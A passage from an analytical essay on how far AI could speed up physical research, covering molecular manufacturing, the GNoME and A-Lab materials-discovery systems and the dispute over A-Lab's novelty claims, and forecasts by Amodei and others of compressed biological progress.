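|---|---|---|
| Ribosome, making protein | 20 amino acids a second (measured) | 8,700 years |
| Microscope, placing carbon pairs | One pair a minute (assumed) | 48 million years |
| One of Drexler's arms, placing carbon pairs | One million pairs a second (projected) | 290 days |

A single machine is far too slow in every row, including Drexler's. Cells make enough material because each has thousands of ribosomes and because cells multiply. Drexler's proposal needs the same solution. Making a kilogram an hour would take about 7 million billion of his arms. If one machine and all its copies duplicated themselves every 1,000 seconds, reaching that number would take 53 doublings, or about fifteen hours. The economics of the proposal depend on this self-copying, because otherwise someone would have to build all those arms another way.

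Accuracy has to improve as well. With a 93% success rate, the chance of placing a hundred pairs without a mistake is roughly one in 900. For an even chance of making a flawless part with a million placements, the error rate would have to be below one in a million. Inspection and repair would make this easier, as would designing parts that still work with a few atoms out of place. Blue and colleagues have already corrected one mistake by picking up a stray silicon atom. Even so, an X of 18 atoms is very far from an arm that can build another arm.

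### What an AGI could work out in advance

An AGI might try to close much of that gap by simulation. The equations of quantum mechanics describe how electrons behave, and electrons determine which bonds form, so in principle a computer could predict every step. But titotal, who runs such simulations for a living, thinks theory won't make experiments unnecessary. The exact equations are far too hard to solve for all but the smallest systems, and the approximations scientists use instead need much more computing power as the number of atoms grows.

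The standard method for this work is density functional theory, which simplifies the problem by calculating how densely electrons fill each region of space. In its usual form, the computing required rises with the cube of the number of atoms, so ten times as many atoms take 1,000 times as much computing. A more accurate method, which chemists often treat as the gold standard, scales with the seventh power, so ten times as many atoms take 10 million times as much. A computer a million times faster could handle 100 times as many atoms with the first method but only about seven times as many with the second. The computing needed for an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of atoms.

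Still, these computing requirements are for particular methods, and an AGI might find better ones. Chemists already save a lot of computing by ignoring the weak influence of distant atoms on one another. They also train AI programs on accurate calculations and use the programs to simulate much larger systems, though the predictions may fail for arrangements unlike those in the training data. A single placement also doesn't need a huge simulation. Cowie and colleagues used quantum mechanics for the atoms near the reaction and an approximation that takes less computing for the rest.

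A more serious difficulty is that small errors in a calculation can reverse its prediction. When the researchers pull their molecule back, either its bond to the carbon breaks or the carbon's bond to the surface does. Blue and colleagues calculated the strengths of these bonds as 5.213 and 5.184 electronvolts respectively, a difference of 0.029. Chemists usually call a calculation accurate if it is within about 0.043 electronvolts of the true value. Cowie and colleagues, using a different calculation, got a difference about twice as large. In both calculations the carbon's bond to the molecule was slightly stronger, which on its own would suggest that the carbon should come away with the molecule, but on the hydrogen-covered surface it nearly always stayed behind.

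A fuller simulation, which followed the atoms through the whole movement, did end with the carbon on the surface. The team proposes it as an explanation of the result, but explaining a result is easier than predicting one. Moriarty's former colleagues on the theoretical side had a similar problem with an earlier tool. titotal recounts that the tool failed to leave its carbon behind four times out of five in one of their simulations, and succeeded every time in a later, more advanced one. He distrusts the second result, but nobody could say which was right without an experiment.

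A good designer would try to avoid such narrow margins. When Blue and colleagues replaced germanium with carbon, they raised the calculated strength of the tool's bond to 5.488 electronvolts, well above that of the competing bond. They expected the new molecule to favour removing silicon, and it did so every time. An AGI could search millions of possible tools for reactions with margins this wide, so that errors in the simulation no longer mattered. This is close to what Drexler told Smalley an engineer should do, and it is probably the most valuable contribution better thinking could make here. It would reduce failed experiments, perhaps by a lot.

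Better thinking might also have spared Moriarty's team ten months on diamond; titotal suggests that the theorists would have produced something more useful if they had studied silicon as well. An AGI might have thought in an afternoon of turning the microscope upside down, a clever idea that helped with a problem that had frustrated experimenters for decades. But the missing tools had to be made as well as designed. The sixty people who signed the paper by Barrera and colleagues had to synthesise a new molecule, etch and heat silicon chips, and build their own microscope head.

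titotal makes a similar point about the plan to let protein machines build the first stiff ones. A protein device would still have to do the same difficult chemistry, with an arm that wobbles more than a computer-controlled needle. He also describes simulations in which two carbon-carrying tools stick to each other or tear hydrogen off each other, and wonders how a protein robot would prevent that. CBN's iodine caps are one partial answer, because they keep each tool inactive until its turn. Proteins do have one big advantage over microscopes, which is that a laboratory can make trillions of them at a time.

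In 2023, titotal guessed that molecular manufacturing was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all. In the longest exchange under his essay, a commenter objected that the current rate was irrelevant because the question was whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. The commenter put the chance of some very powerful nanofactory at about 50%, but the chance of one made of diamond-like material at only about 5%. titotal still guessed that the superintelligences could not do it. But both were at least 95% confident that somebody could in principle build self-copying machines more impressive than today's living things.

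They mainly disagreed about laboratories. The commenter expected good ideas to be easy to come by, and a shortage of either computing power or data to correct the simulations. titotal expected a shortage of experiments. He argued that people who prepare samples and maintain equipment work at human speed, and that replacing them requires an automated laboratory, which people would first have to build. He thought this would probably take more than a few years. The commenter thought it might take less than a year, or a couple at most, if the superintelligences had a whole nation's help. Both acknowledged that they were guessing. CBN's progress makes titotal's 60 years look somewhat too long, but it came from a large team with working microscopes, which is the resource he said an AGI would be short of.

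## Predicted crystals and a robot laboratory: GNoME, A-Lab and their successors

A-Lab, at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, is a simple version of the automated laboratory that titotal thought an AGI would have to wait for. Software chooses the experiments, and robots carry them out by mixing powders, baking them and examining the results with X-rays. A-Lab's first results appeared in *Nature* on 29 November 2023, the same day as those of GNoME, a Google DeepMind program that predicts new crystals. Both systems are old by AI standards, but they are a useful test of the discovery link. Making a crystal requires no patients or living cells, so if AI can speed up physical research anywhere, it should be able to do so here.

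### What "stable" means

Batteries, solar cells and computer chips depend on inorganic crystals. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes GNoME, which started from about 48,000 crystals that earlier calculations had classed as stable. GNoME swapped some elements in known crystals for others, which produced more than a billion candidates over the whole project. A neural network estimated each candidate's energy, and the team checked the promising ones with density functional theory. The results became training data for the next round.

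At first, fewer than 6% of the structures the network picked passed the check. After six rounds, more than 80% did, so the same number of compute-intensive calculations yielded at least 13 times as many stable crystals. This is a large gain from intelligence, though the search took place entirely in a computer.

In these calculations, a crystal is stable if no mixture of other known substances with the same overall composition has lower energy. Suppose two imaginary elements, A and B, each have zero energy in pure form, the compound AB has an energy of −0.60 electronvolts per atom, and a proposed compound, A₂B, has −0.50. The three atoms of A₂B could instead form one unit of AB with an atom of A left over, but that mixture averages −0.40, so A₂B counts as stable. If somebody later finds an arrangement of AB with an energy of −0.80, the mixture's average drops to −0.53 and A₂B is no longer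 stable.

GNoME therefore has two headline figures. It found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with previously known materials, but only 381,000 were still stable when the team also compared the new structures with one another. The new crystals also displaced at least 5,000 older ones, and Merchant and colleagues expect future discoveries to displace some of theirs.

The label has other limits. The calculation applies at absolute zero and doesn't show how to make the crystal. Diamond would fail the test because graphite has slightly less energy at ordinary pressure, even though diamonds last. A crystal that passes might still be impossible to make if its ingredients always form something else first.

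The results also depend on which approximation the researchers use. Merchant and colleagues repeated some of their calculations with a more accurate one, and about 85% of the crystals stayed stable. Aduru (2026), in *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts*, broke the 139,541 published recalculations down by type of material. Overall, 13% of the crystals lost their "stable" label, compared with 4% for one group of metal alloys and 31% for one group of oxides containing metals such as iron or nickel. Aduru compares two calculations, so these percentages are not error rates for real materials. Still, the label is much less secure for some oxides than for some alloys, which matters to a chemist deciding what to make.

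The best evidence that GNoME's predictions correspond to real materials is that 736 of the 381,000, about 0.2%, matched crystals that laboratories had made without using GNoME. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) lists another comparison with the main database of known crystals, which found seventeen GNoME structures that chemists had recently made. Hardly anyone has tried to make the other predicted crystals, so these small numbers don't show that those predictions are wrong.

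### From a target to a powder

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how A-Lab works. The team took its targets from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated materials, and used DeepMind's GNoME database only as a cross-check. It looked for compounds that were stable or very nearly so and did not appear in its collections of known syntheses. It left out radioactive, toxic and very rare elements. Of the 432 remaining candidates, 146 were expected to survive in air, and the team chose 57 of these whose ingredients were easy to get.

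For each target, an AI program trained on published syntheses suggested up to five sets of ingredients, and another program suggested a temperature. Chemists often begin the same way, with a recipe for a similar compound. Robots then weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces and ground the product.

The next step was to identify what the furnace had made. A crystal scatters X-rays most strongly at certain angles, which depend on how its atoms are arranged, so its pattern of peaks helps identify it. Software compared each sample's pattern with those of known crystals and with a simulated pattern for the target. An attempt counted as a success if the software estimated that more than half of the sample was the target.

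If none of the first recipes worked, another program chose the next attempt. It assumed that solid powders react two at a time, worked out which pairs had reacted, and looked for ingredients that would avoid intermediate products with little energy left to release in forming the target. For one compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen, the early recipes led to intermediates that would release only 0.008 electronvolts per atom in that final step. The program found a route whose intermediate would release 0.077, and the yield rose by about 70%. A-Lab also recorded the reactions it had observed, so it could skip recipes that would lead to the same intermediates. This ruled out up to 80% of the possible recipes without an experiment, much as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect of a careful researcher.

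The table shows how long one round took. The final temperature varied, and 1,000 °C is an assumption.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Mixing the powders | 9 minutes |
| Slow heating to 300 °C | About 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Faster heating to 1,000 °C | About 47 minutes |
| Holding at that temperature | 4 hours |
| X-ray scan | 8 minutes |

This comes to almost seven and a half hours, not counting drying the mixture and cooling the product. A-Lab was able to test 353 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day, because each furnace could hold up to eight samples.

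### Were any of the compounds new?

The paper first appeared as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. It claimed that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets, a success rate of 71%, and that people had made two more by regrinding and reheating A-Lab's products. As far as the team knew, 52 of the 58 targets had no previously reported synthesis.

Chemists at Princeton University and University College London reviewed all 43 compounds and concluded that none was new (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*). They counted 36 as claimed full successes and found at least one serious error in the analysis of 35. In 18 cases the proposed structure fitted the X-ray data very badly. In 8, the A-Lab team had fitted the data with a different structure from the one it had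 predicted, and in 3 the compound was already in the database of known crystals.

The most common error, in 24 of the 36, involved the order of the atoms. For example, the Materials Project predicted a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen in which the magnesium and nickel atoms occupy separate, regularly repeating positions. Chemists have known for many years that the two metals can also mix at random in the same positions. The sample lacked the extra X-ray peaks that the ordered version would produce, so it was almost certainly the familiar random mixture. Five other compounds were probably variants of a lead-based yellow pigment that the ancient Egyptians used. In some of these, the metals scatter X-rays so similarly that a scan could hardly have distinguished an ordered crystal from a disordered one.

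This error began with the choice of targets, so faster robots would not have prevented it. The standard calculations put a whole atom in each position, so the Materials Project contains no randomly mixed crystals. An ordered version of a well-known mixture can therefore look like an undiscovered material. Leeman and colleagues noticed similar cases in the small part of GNoME's database that they examined.

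Leeman and colleagues also objected to how A-Lab tested its successes. Showing that the target fits the data is not enough, because a mixture of known substances might fit just as well. A careful chemist tries to rule that out first, then checks the sample's composition by another method. They also call it anomalous in their field to accept a sample that is only half target material.

*Nature* published a correction in January 2026, more than two years after the paper. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) write in *Author Correction* that they intended "novel" to mean new to the platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They re-analysed the other 40 successes by hand, confirming 36 and calling 4 inconclusive, and reviewers checked the work. The official result is now 36 of 57, or 63%. These 36 are not the same 36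 compounds that Leeman and colleagues examined. The correction also replaced "novel" with "inorganic" in the paper's title.

The correction concedes the point about novelty, which was the more important one. It doesn't concede that most of the identifications were wrong, but the corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success and says that many samples contained prominent by-products. It is perhaps fairest to say that A-Lab was good at making compounds it had no recipe for, most of which chemists already knew in some form. That is still impressive for a robot, but it does not amount to discovering 41 materials. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review of the field, still gives the original figure of 41 new compounds from 58 targets.

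*Raw Data as the Verification Layer* reports that for 89% of metal–organic frameworks, a family of porous crystals, no independent laboratory had remade the material within 5 to 11 years of publication. An AGI that learned chemistry from the literature would also learn these unchecked claims. It might spot many of the mistakes from published graphs, as Leeman and colleagues did, but it would need a fresh sample of the material to find others.

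### Which delays the robots removed

A-Lab removed most of the manual handling. People still filled the powder bottles, cleaned the X-ray sample holders and dealt with faults, but they didn't have to weigh and grind hundreds of samples. A-Lab also worked at night, though this is a smaller gain than it sounds, since a chemist can load a furnace in the evening and go home. The robots saved time when a run ended overnight, because they could unload the furnace before morning.

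Recipes based on the literature produced 30 of A-Lab's 36 confirmed compounds, and only 6 needed the program that chose the next test by learning from the lab's own failures. As with AlphaFold, much of the success came from data that people had collected over decades.

Most of each round was furnace time, which faster decisions would not shorten. An AGI that made every decision instantly could still take one target through at most three rounds a day. It could save time by needing fewer rounds, and there was plenty of room for that because 70% of the recipes failed.

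Slow reactions also hindered 11 of the 17 targets that A-Lab failed to make. Atoms in a solid have to move from one grain to the next, and a reaction that releases little energy may hardly start. The usual remedies are more heat, more time or another round of grinding, but A-Lab's software could not choose any of them. When people reground some of the products and heated them to higher temperatures, they made two more of the targets. An AGI would know these remedies, so better decisions could have prevented some of the failures. But an AGI would still have to wait while samples heated for longer, and Szymanski and colleagues say that they could have made purer samples by holding them at temperature for more than four hours.

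Some other materials need much less waiting. The review mentioned above describes a laboratory that makes thin films for solar cells from liquids, with an estimated output of 216 devices per working day. For others, measurement can be the scarce resource. *Autonomous Synthesis of Nanoparticles with Target Scattering Patterns* describes ScatterLab, which used a statistical program to work out how to make two kinds of gold nanoparticle. It needed the intense X-rays of a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that many research groups share. The campaign there took four days with X-rays and one without.

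At A-Lab's pace of 57 targets in 17 days, one laboratory would need about 310 years to attempt all of GNoME's 381,000 crystals. A thousand laboratories would need less than four months, if they could handle every kind of material. The backlog therefore depends mainly on money and equipment, and an AGI that could get more robots built would shorten it. An AGI could also choose which crystals to attempt. Merchant and colleagues identified 528 that might conduct lithium ions well enough for use in batteries, and a single A-Lab could attempt them all in about five months.

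In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect this problem to spread. They argue that as ideas come to cost almost nothing, the bottleneck will shift to the equipment and money needed to test them, and automated thinking alone will "merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench". But they also point out that tests can become much cheaper, as happened when the cost of reading a human genome fell by several orders of magnitude.

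### A general AI model chooses the experiments

A-Lab's software was built for one kind of chemistry. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5, a general AI model, designed the tests for Ginkgo's automated laboratory. They aimed to lower the cost of cell-free protein production, in which ribosomes and other parts taken from cells make protein in a well of liquid. The output depends on the amounts of many ingredients, such as salts, sugars and amino acids, which interact in ways that are hard to predict.

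GPT-5 proposed mixtures, a program checked that the robots could prepare them, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. In six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. The best mixture produced a fluorescent test protein at a cost per gram 40% below the lowest previously published. The two companies measured this themselves and both have a commercial interest in the result, so a measurement from an independent laboratory would be stronger evidence. They tested only one protein in one cell-free system, and people still had to prepare and load the materials.

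According to OpenAI, once GPT-5 had access to the internet and relevant papers, it took three rounds and two months to beat the previous best. The reactions take hours, so most of that time must have gone on other work, such as preparing materials and running thousands of mixtures. Better logistics could probably reduce much of that delay.

This is also a small example of the feedback link, because the protein designers described earlier need protein to test. If protein were their only expense, a 40% saving would let them buy 1.67 times as much for the same money. But cheaper protein wouldn't shorten a laboratory's two-week wait for a delivery.

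### From grams to tonnes

A-Lab makes a few grams of powder at a time, enough to build a test device, but a battery factory needs tonnes. In a large kiln, the middle of a batch heats more slowly than the outside, and cheap raw materials contain impurities that a laboratory's ingredients don't. The manufacturer must also check whether the material works with the product's other components.

All this tends to take much longer than making the first sample. Yang's *Scaling Materials Discovery with Self Driving Labs* puts the average time from laboratory to deployment at 20 years. The chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik gave a similar figure for biological materials, 20 to 30 years from discovery to commercial scale, at a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Autonomous Materials Discovery and Optimization* (2023). If making and identifying a new material takes two of the 20 years, an automated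 laboratory that did it instantly would cut the total to 18 years, a speed-up of only about 1.1 times.

But the other 18 years, like the long histories in *Contra EY*, include delays that an AGI could shorten. Durability testing is harder to speed up. A company that promises ten years of use from a battery can't wait ten years to test it, so engineers age test cells faster by keeping them hot. This works as long as heat causes the same kind of damage as normal aging, and engineers can only be sure of that for a new material by keeping a few cells at normal temperature and waiting.

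## A century of biology in ten years: Amodei's forecast and a test of it

Biology involves even more waiting than materials science, because cells have to divide and animals have to grow up. Even so, Amodei predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI will let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He calls this the "compressed 21st century" and expects it to bring treatments for nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and an end to most cancers. He has worked as a biologist and heads a company that sells AI. He warns that many of the details will turn out to be wrong.

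The ten years in Amodei's forecast start when "powerful AI" exists, a term he prefers to AGI. He means an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, runs in millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

### The forecast as an argument

The forecast rests on five premises.

1. Powerful AI can do everything a biologist does. It can direct experiments through robots or human assistants, and invent new methods, as well as analyse data.
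2. A small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are new tools for measuring living things or changing them.
3. With many more talented researchers, such discoveries would come at least ten times as often.
4. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers can work on many at once.
5. Nearly everything else in biology and medicine follows from them.

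Ten times the usual rate for 5 to 10 years gives 50 to 100 years of progress.

Amodei defends the third premise with some history. The same few people often make several of the big discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the projects were small and unfashionable, so a shortage of money can't have been the main constraint. And people could have made some of the discoveries years earlier. The first point is weaker than it looks, since a scientist who has made one big discovery usually gets a bigger laboratory and better students for the next.

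The fifth premise matters more than its place on the list suggests. If biologists make one major discovery a year and each leads to a treatment eight years later, ten years bring 10 treatments. If powerful AI then raises the rate to ten discoveries a year but the delay stays the same, the next ten years bring 28, with no gain for the first eight years because those treatments still come from old discoveries. If the delay for new discoveries were one year, the ten years would bring more than 90. So a tenfold rate of discovery is enough for the forecast only if the follow-up work also becomes much faster. Amodei expects that, partly because he thinks clinical trials go much faster when a drug works very well.

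The discoveries could form a cascade, because most are research tools and each could speed up the next. Amodei also mentions some links between fields, such as better materials leading to better medical implants. But the fourth premise weakens the case for a cascade, because the more independent the discoveries are, the less each one helps the others. He forecasts a steady tenfold rate, which would be an enormous one-time acceleration. He thinks AI will probably help to build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine, because things other than intelligence will increasingly limit progress.

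### Five limits, and why he doubts a century in one year

Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and a laboratory with plenty of intelligence may likewise be short of something else. He lists five such limits:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cell cultures and chemical reactions can take days or weeks.
- **Missing data.** Biologists have plenty of measurements, but few that isolate one effect from the thousands of other things going on in a cell.
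- **Complexity.** Some systems are hard to predict even with a good model. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so a huge increase in computing power extends the forecast only slightly.
- **People.** Laws, habits and institutions can slow a project down or require human involvement.
- **Physical laws.** More intelligence doesn't change them.

He thinks the first three are the main limits in biology and that people become a limit later, when trials begin. He also expects AI to find ways around many of the limits over time, for example by learning from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals.

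Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although the two require similar rates of progress. His reason is that experiments take a minimum amount of time and researchers have to repeat them a minimum number of times. Suppose every project needs three rounds of experiments and each round takes six months. Then even a million researchers couldn't finish a project within a year. In ten years, though, they could finish thousands of projects in parallel, including chains of up to six in which each project depends on the one before.

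By the same reasoning, the forecast could fail for long chains of dependent discoveries. If the next century of biology includes a chain of twenty discoveries, each of which needs the previous one, that chain takes 30 years at 18 months per link, even if most other discoveries are independent. AI could then deliver most of a century's progress in ten years but not the discoveries at the end of the chain, which might well include the hardest goals, such as slowing ageing. Amodei says that many discoveries, perhaps most, are independent, but he doesn't estimate how long the longest chains are.

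### Could CRISPR have come earlier?

His main example of an overdue discovery is CRISPR, which many bacteria use to defend themselves against viruses. They store fragments of viral DNA between short repeated sequences in their own DNA and copy the fragments into RNA. The RNA guides a protein that cuts matching DNA. Biologists now use one version of the system to cut and edit genes at places they choose.

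Amodei writes that scientists had known of this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s and took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. The dates are right, but for most of those years nobody knew that it was part of an immune system. In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues at Osaka University found the repeats next to a gene they were studying in *E. coli* and reported that the biological significance of the sequences was unknown.

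The clue was in the stretches of DNA between the repeats. *The Heroes of CRISPR* (2016), by the geneticist Eric Lander, describes how in 2003 Francisco Mojica of the University of Alicante compared 4,500 of these stretches with the DNA in public databases. Only 88 resembled anything known, and about two-thirds of those, little more than 1% of the total, matched viruses or other DNA that invades bacteria. In 1987 the databases contained far less DNA, and scientists did not publish the first complete genome of a bacterium until 1995. A brilliant reader in 1987 might have guessed that the stretches were part of an immune system, but would have had almost no data to check the guess against.

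After 2003 the history fits Amodei's account better. Several journals rejected Mojica's paper before one published it in 2005. In 2007 Rodolphe Barrangou, Philippe Horvath and colleagues showed that bacteria became resistant to a virus when they acquired a fragment of its DNA. Researchers then spent several years working out which parts the system needs. In 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues showed that they could direct its cutting protein, Cas9, to DNA of their choice. Early in 2013 other teams used it to edit human cells.

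A much cleverer biologist might have noticed the viral matches in the late 1990s, guessed at the editing tool soon afterwards and needed fewer experiments to find the parts. That could have brought the tool forward by about ten years. This is only a guess, but it supports a limited version of the premise, in which better thinking brings a discovery forward, but no earlier than when the necessary data exist.

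It gives less support to a lasting tenfold rate. If biologists make one major discovery a year, and each was possible ten years before they made it, then about ten discoveries are overdue at any time. A perfect researcher would make all ten at once. After that, new discoveries would become possible at the old rate of one a year, unless the data also came in faster. This gives 20 discoveries in the first decade instead of 10, but Amodei's forecast requires about 100.

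Amodei would have two good replies. First, people may miss most of the discoveries they could make, which would make the backlog much larger than the delays suggest. He thinks hundreds are waiting. We can't check this against history, because the historical record includes only the discoveries people did make. Second, he expects AI to design the instruments that produce new data. But then the forecast depends on how fast laboratories can build and use those instruments.

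### Counting researchers instead of discoveries

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reach a similar forecast using a different method. They argue that AI is likely to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They begin by asking how fast the total amount of thinking that goes into research is growing.

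Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The number of AI systems that companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse attribute this growth to an annual increase of about 2.5-fold in the computing hardware available for running AI, and to software improvements that let the same hardware do about ten times as much work each year. As evidence for the software figure, they note that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) in late 2022, and that less than three years later a faster and better model cost about 4 cents. If further improvements to trained models continue to add a factor of three, the growth rate would be 75-fold a year.

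Even 25-fold annual growth in AI research effort adds little to the world's total while AI does only a tiny part of the research. The effect becomes large once AI contributes as much as all human researchers combined. A century of growth at 4% a year multiplies research effort by about 50. If AI effort kept growing 25-fold a year after matching human effort, the total would grow 50-fold in less than a year and a half.

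The argument depends on the trends lasting until AI matches human researchers, and for some time afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some slowing. They estimate that the effective computing power used in training, which combines hardware and better methods, could grow about ten million-fold over ten years. That is about five times a year, down from more than ten times recently. Even growth well below that would be far faster than anything in the history of human research.

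A bigger problem is that their total counts only thinking. If the number of laboratories grows by 5% a year while the number of AI researchers grows 25-fold, the extra researchers will soon have nothing to experiment with. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress will be uneven. They expect the largest gains where researchers can rely on reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics, computer science and computational biology. They expect less explosive progress where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. They also point out that people and institutions will not speed up to match. To illustrate, they imagine people living through the past century's technological changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

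So the two forecasts agree less than they appear to. MacAskill and Moorhouse could be right about technology as a whole even if a century's worth of medical progress took 30 years.

### What slows a laboratory down

The biology writer Niko McCarty shares Amodei's hopes but thinks he overlooks what happens in the laboratory. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty argues that many of the things slowing biology today are physical, so more computing alone won't remove them.

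One such delay is the time cells take to grow. Biologists often need to copy a piece of DNA and put it into living cells before an experiment can start, which takes up to a week. *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes at best, so one cell needs ten hours to become a billion. McCarty suggests switching to *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes and would reach a billion in less than five hours. The switch would shorten a delay that looks fixed. But human cells divide about once a day and would take a month, and a biologist who studies a human disease often can't use bacteria instead.

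Cost is another constraint. The price of reading a human genome fell about 140,000-fold, from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. The price of making DNA fell only 200-fold, from $20 per letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, and has not fallen since 2020. Encoding a protein of 1,000 amino acids takes 3,000 letters of DNA, which cost $300 to make. An AGI testing a million such proteins would need $300 million for the DNA alone, unless it first found a cheaper way to make it.

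McCarty also thinks biologists know too little about cells to predict what they will do. Nobody can reliably tell, without trying it, whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli*. When researchers deleted the important gene *Akt1* in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the rest seemed entirely normal. Most methods also show a cell at only one moment, but biologists often need to know how it changes from one second to the next.

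Some experiments fail for reasons unrelated to biology. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse, on a project that kept failing at his laboratory in London. After six months, his team discovered that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with the reaction. An AGI might have suspected the gasket much sooner, but it would still have needed someone, or a robot with the right sensors, to notice an oily film in the dish.

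These objections challenge Amodei less than they first appear to, because he expects AI to invent better laboratory tools. He and McCarty mainly disagree about which must come first. McCarty describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which AI would speed up biology, but biologists first need faster experiments and better measurements, partly to train the AI. If he is right, Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin only when laboratories have improved, which may be well after powerful AI arrives. However, McCarty is thinking mainly of models that learn from large biological datasets. The AI in Amodei's forecast is already as capable as a good biologist, and good biologists make discoveries with today's data.

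### An estimate from Vienna

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), based mainly at the Medical University of Vienna, tried to quantify the disagreement. They divided research into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the result, of which only carrying out the experiment is physical. They collected 20 speed-up factors from 16 publications and concluded that current AI could make research about twice as fast. A future AI working at expert level with little supervision, they concluded, might make cognitive tasks 100 times as fast and physical ones 25 times as fast.

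Some of the published speedups are very large. In one comparison, an AI system wrote an encyclopaedia-style article in 8 minutes, 75 to 300 times faster than the 10 to 40 hours human editors reported taking. Others are modest, such as 1.7 times for professional writing and 2.2 times for programming. The large speedups mostly come from systems that do a whole task without help, and they tend to cover a single well-defined task, while a research project includes many others.

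The physical factors need even more care, because they often measure how many experiments a laboratory completes rather than how long each one takes. For example, Hebenstreit and colleagues credit an automated chemistry system with a roughly 40-fold speed-up. It ran 688 experiments in 8 days, and a chemist would have needed about half a day for each. But the system handled 16 samples at once. If every batch was full, it ran 43 batches of about four and a half hours each, so a single experiment took about as long as it would take a chemist. The speed-up therefore applies mainly to experiments that can run side by side.

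One of the protein engineering projects in the review took six months, compared with an estimated 6 to 12 months by ordinary methods. The researchers thought that better planning could cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. That would be 15 to 50 times as fast as ordinary methods, but nobody had achieved it. A ceiling of 25 times for speeding up physical work therefore assumes that laboratories will solve problems such as the shipping delays that slowed this project.

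Hebenstreit and colleagues applied the ceilings to a hypothetical project that takes 36 months today. With the most capable AI, it takes 3.6 months. Three of those months are fixed, and the other 33 months of today's work shrink to 0.6, a speed-up of 55 times. The whole project becomes ten times faster, which happens to match Amodei's figure but isn't independent evidence for it, because the result depends almost entirely on the assumed three fixed months. The table changes only the fixed time and keeps the speed-up of 55 times for everything else.

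| Fixed time in the 36-month project | New duration | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.6 months | 22 times |
| 3 months (the Vienna example) | 3.6 months | 10 times |
| 6 months | 6.5 months | 5.5 times |
| 12 months | 12.4 months | 2.9 times |

A project that follows mice for a year belongs in the bottom row, and one that tests proteins in a dish might belong in the top row. The invented project shows how much depends on the fixed time, but not how much fixed time a typical project contains. To find that out, somebody would have to go through many real projects and record what the researchers were waiting for.

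The team also interviewed eight senior biomedical researchers. Nearly all of them thought the speed-up factors for experiments were too high, and they were sceptical about the design of experiments as well. They found it more plausible that AI would greatly speed up writing, reviewing and publishing papers. All eight expected the scientific community to adopt new tools slowly.

Eight people are too few to measure what biologists believe. Even if the team had picked them at random, there would be about a one in twenty chance of all eight agreeing if only 69% of biologists shared their view. Laboratory experience also doesn't make someone a good judge of future AI. But experienced researchers know where time goes in an experiment, and these eight objected most to the figures for the work they know best. Their objections are a good reason to doubt the factor of 25, though we can't derive a better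 figure from them.

Hebenstreit and colleagues estimated how much AI could speed up the methods biologists use now. They deliberately left out the possibility of replacing experiments with simulations, which matters a great deal to Amodei. Their ceilings therefore apply only to current methods.

### An enzyme system and a dispute

In the spring of 2026 Amodei's company, Anthropic, formed a biology group to find out whether general AI models could speed up discoveries like those he had described. The company reported an early result on 23 September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). According to the post, Claude, the company's AI model, made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

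The scientists asked Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists already use such enzymes as laboratory tools. Goel (2026) reports in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that about 950 copies of Claude examined more than 200,000 of the enzymes in roughly 21 hours. They picked out about 3,500 candidates, then narrowed these to the 20 most promising.

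In a virus that infects bacteria, one copy noticed evenly spaced repeats beside the gene for one of the enzymes. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps, searched the literature for earlier descriptions and wrote a report. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* why an ordinary program might have missed the pattern. Such programs sort sequences by features chosen in advance, so they overlook oddities that nobody anticipated. A human expert can spot such oddities but can't read billions of sequences.

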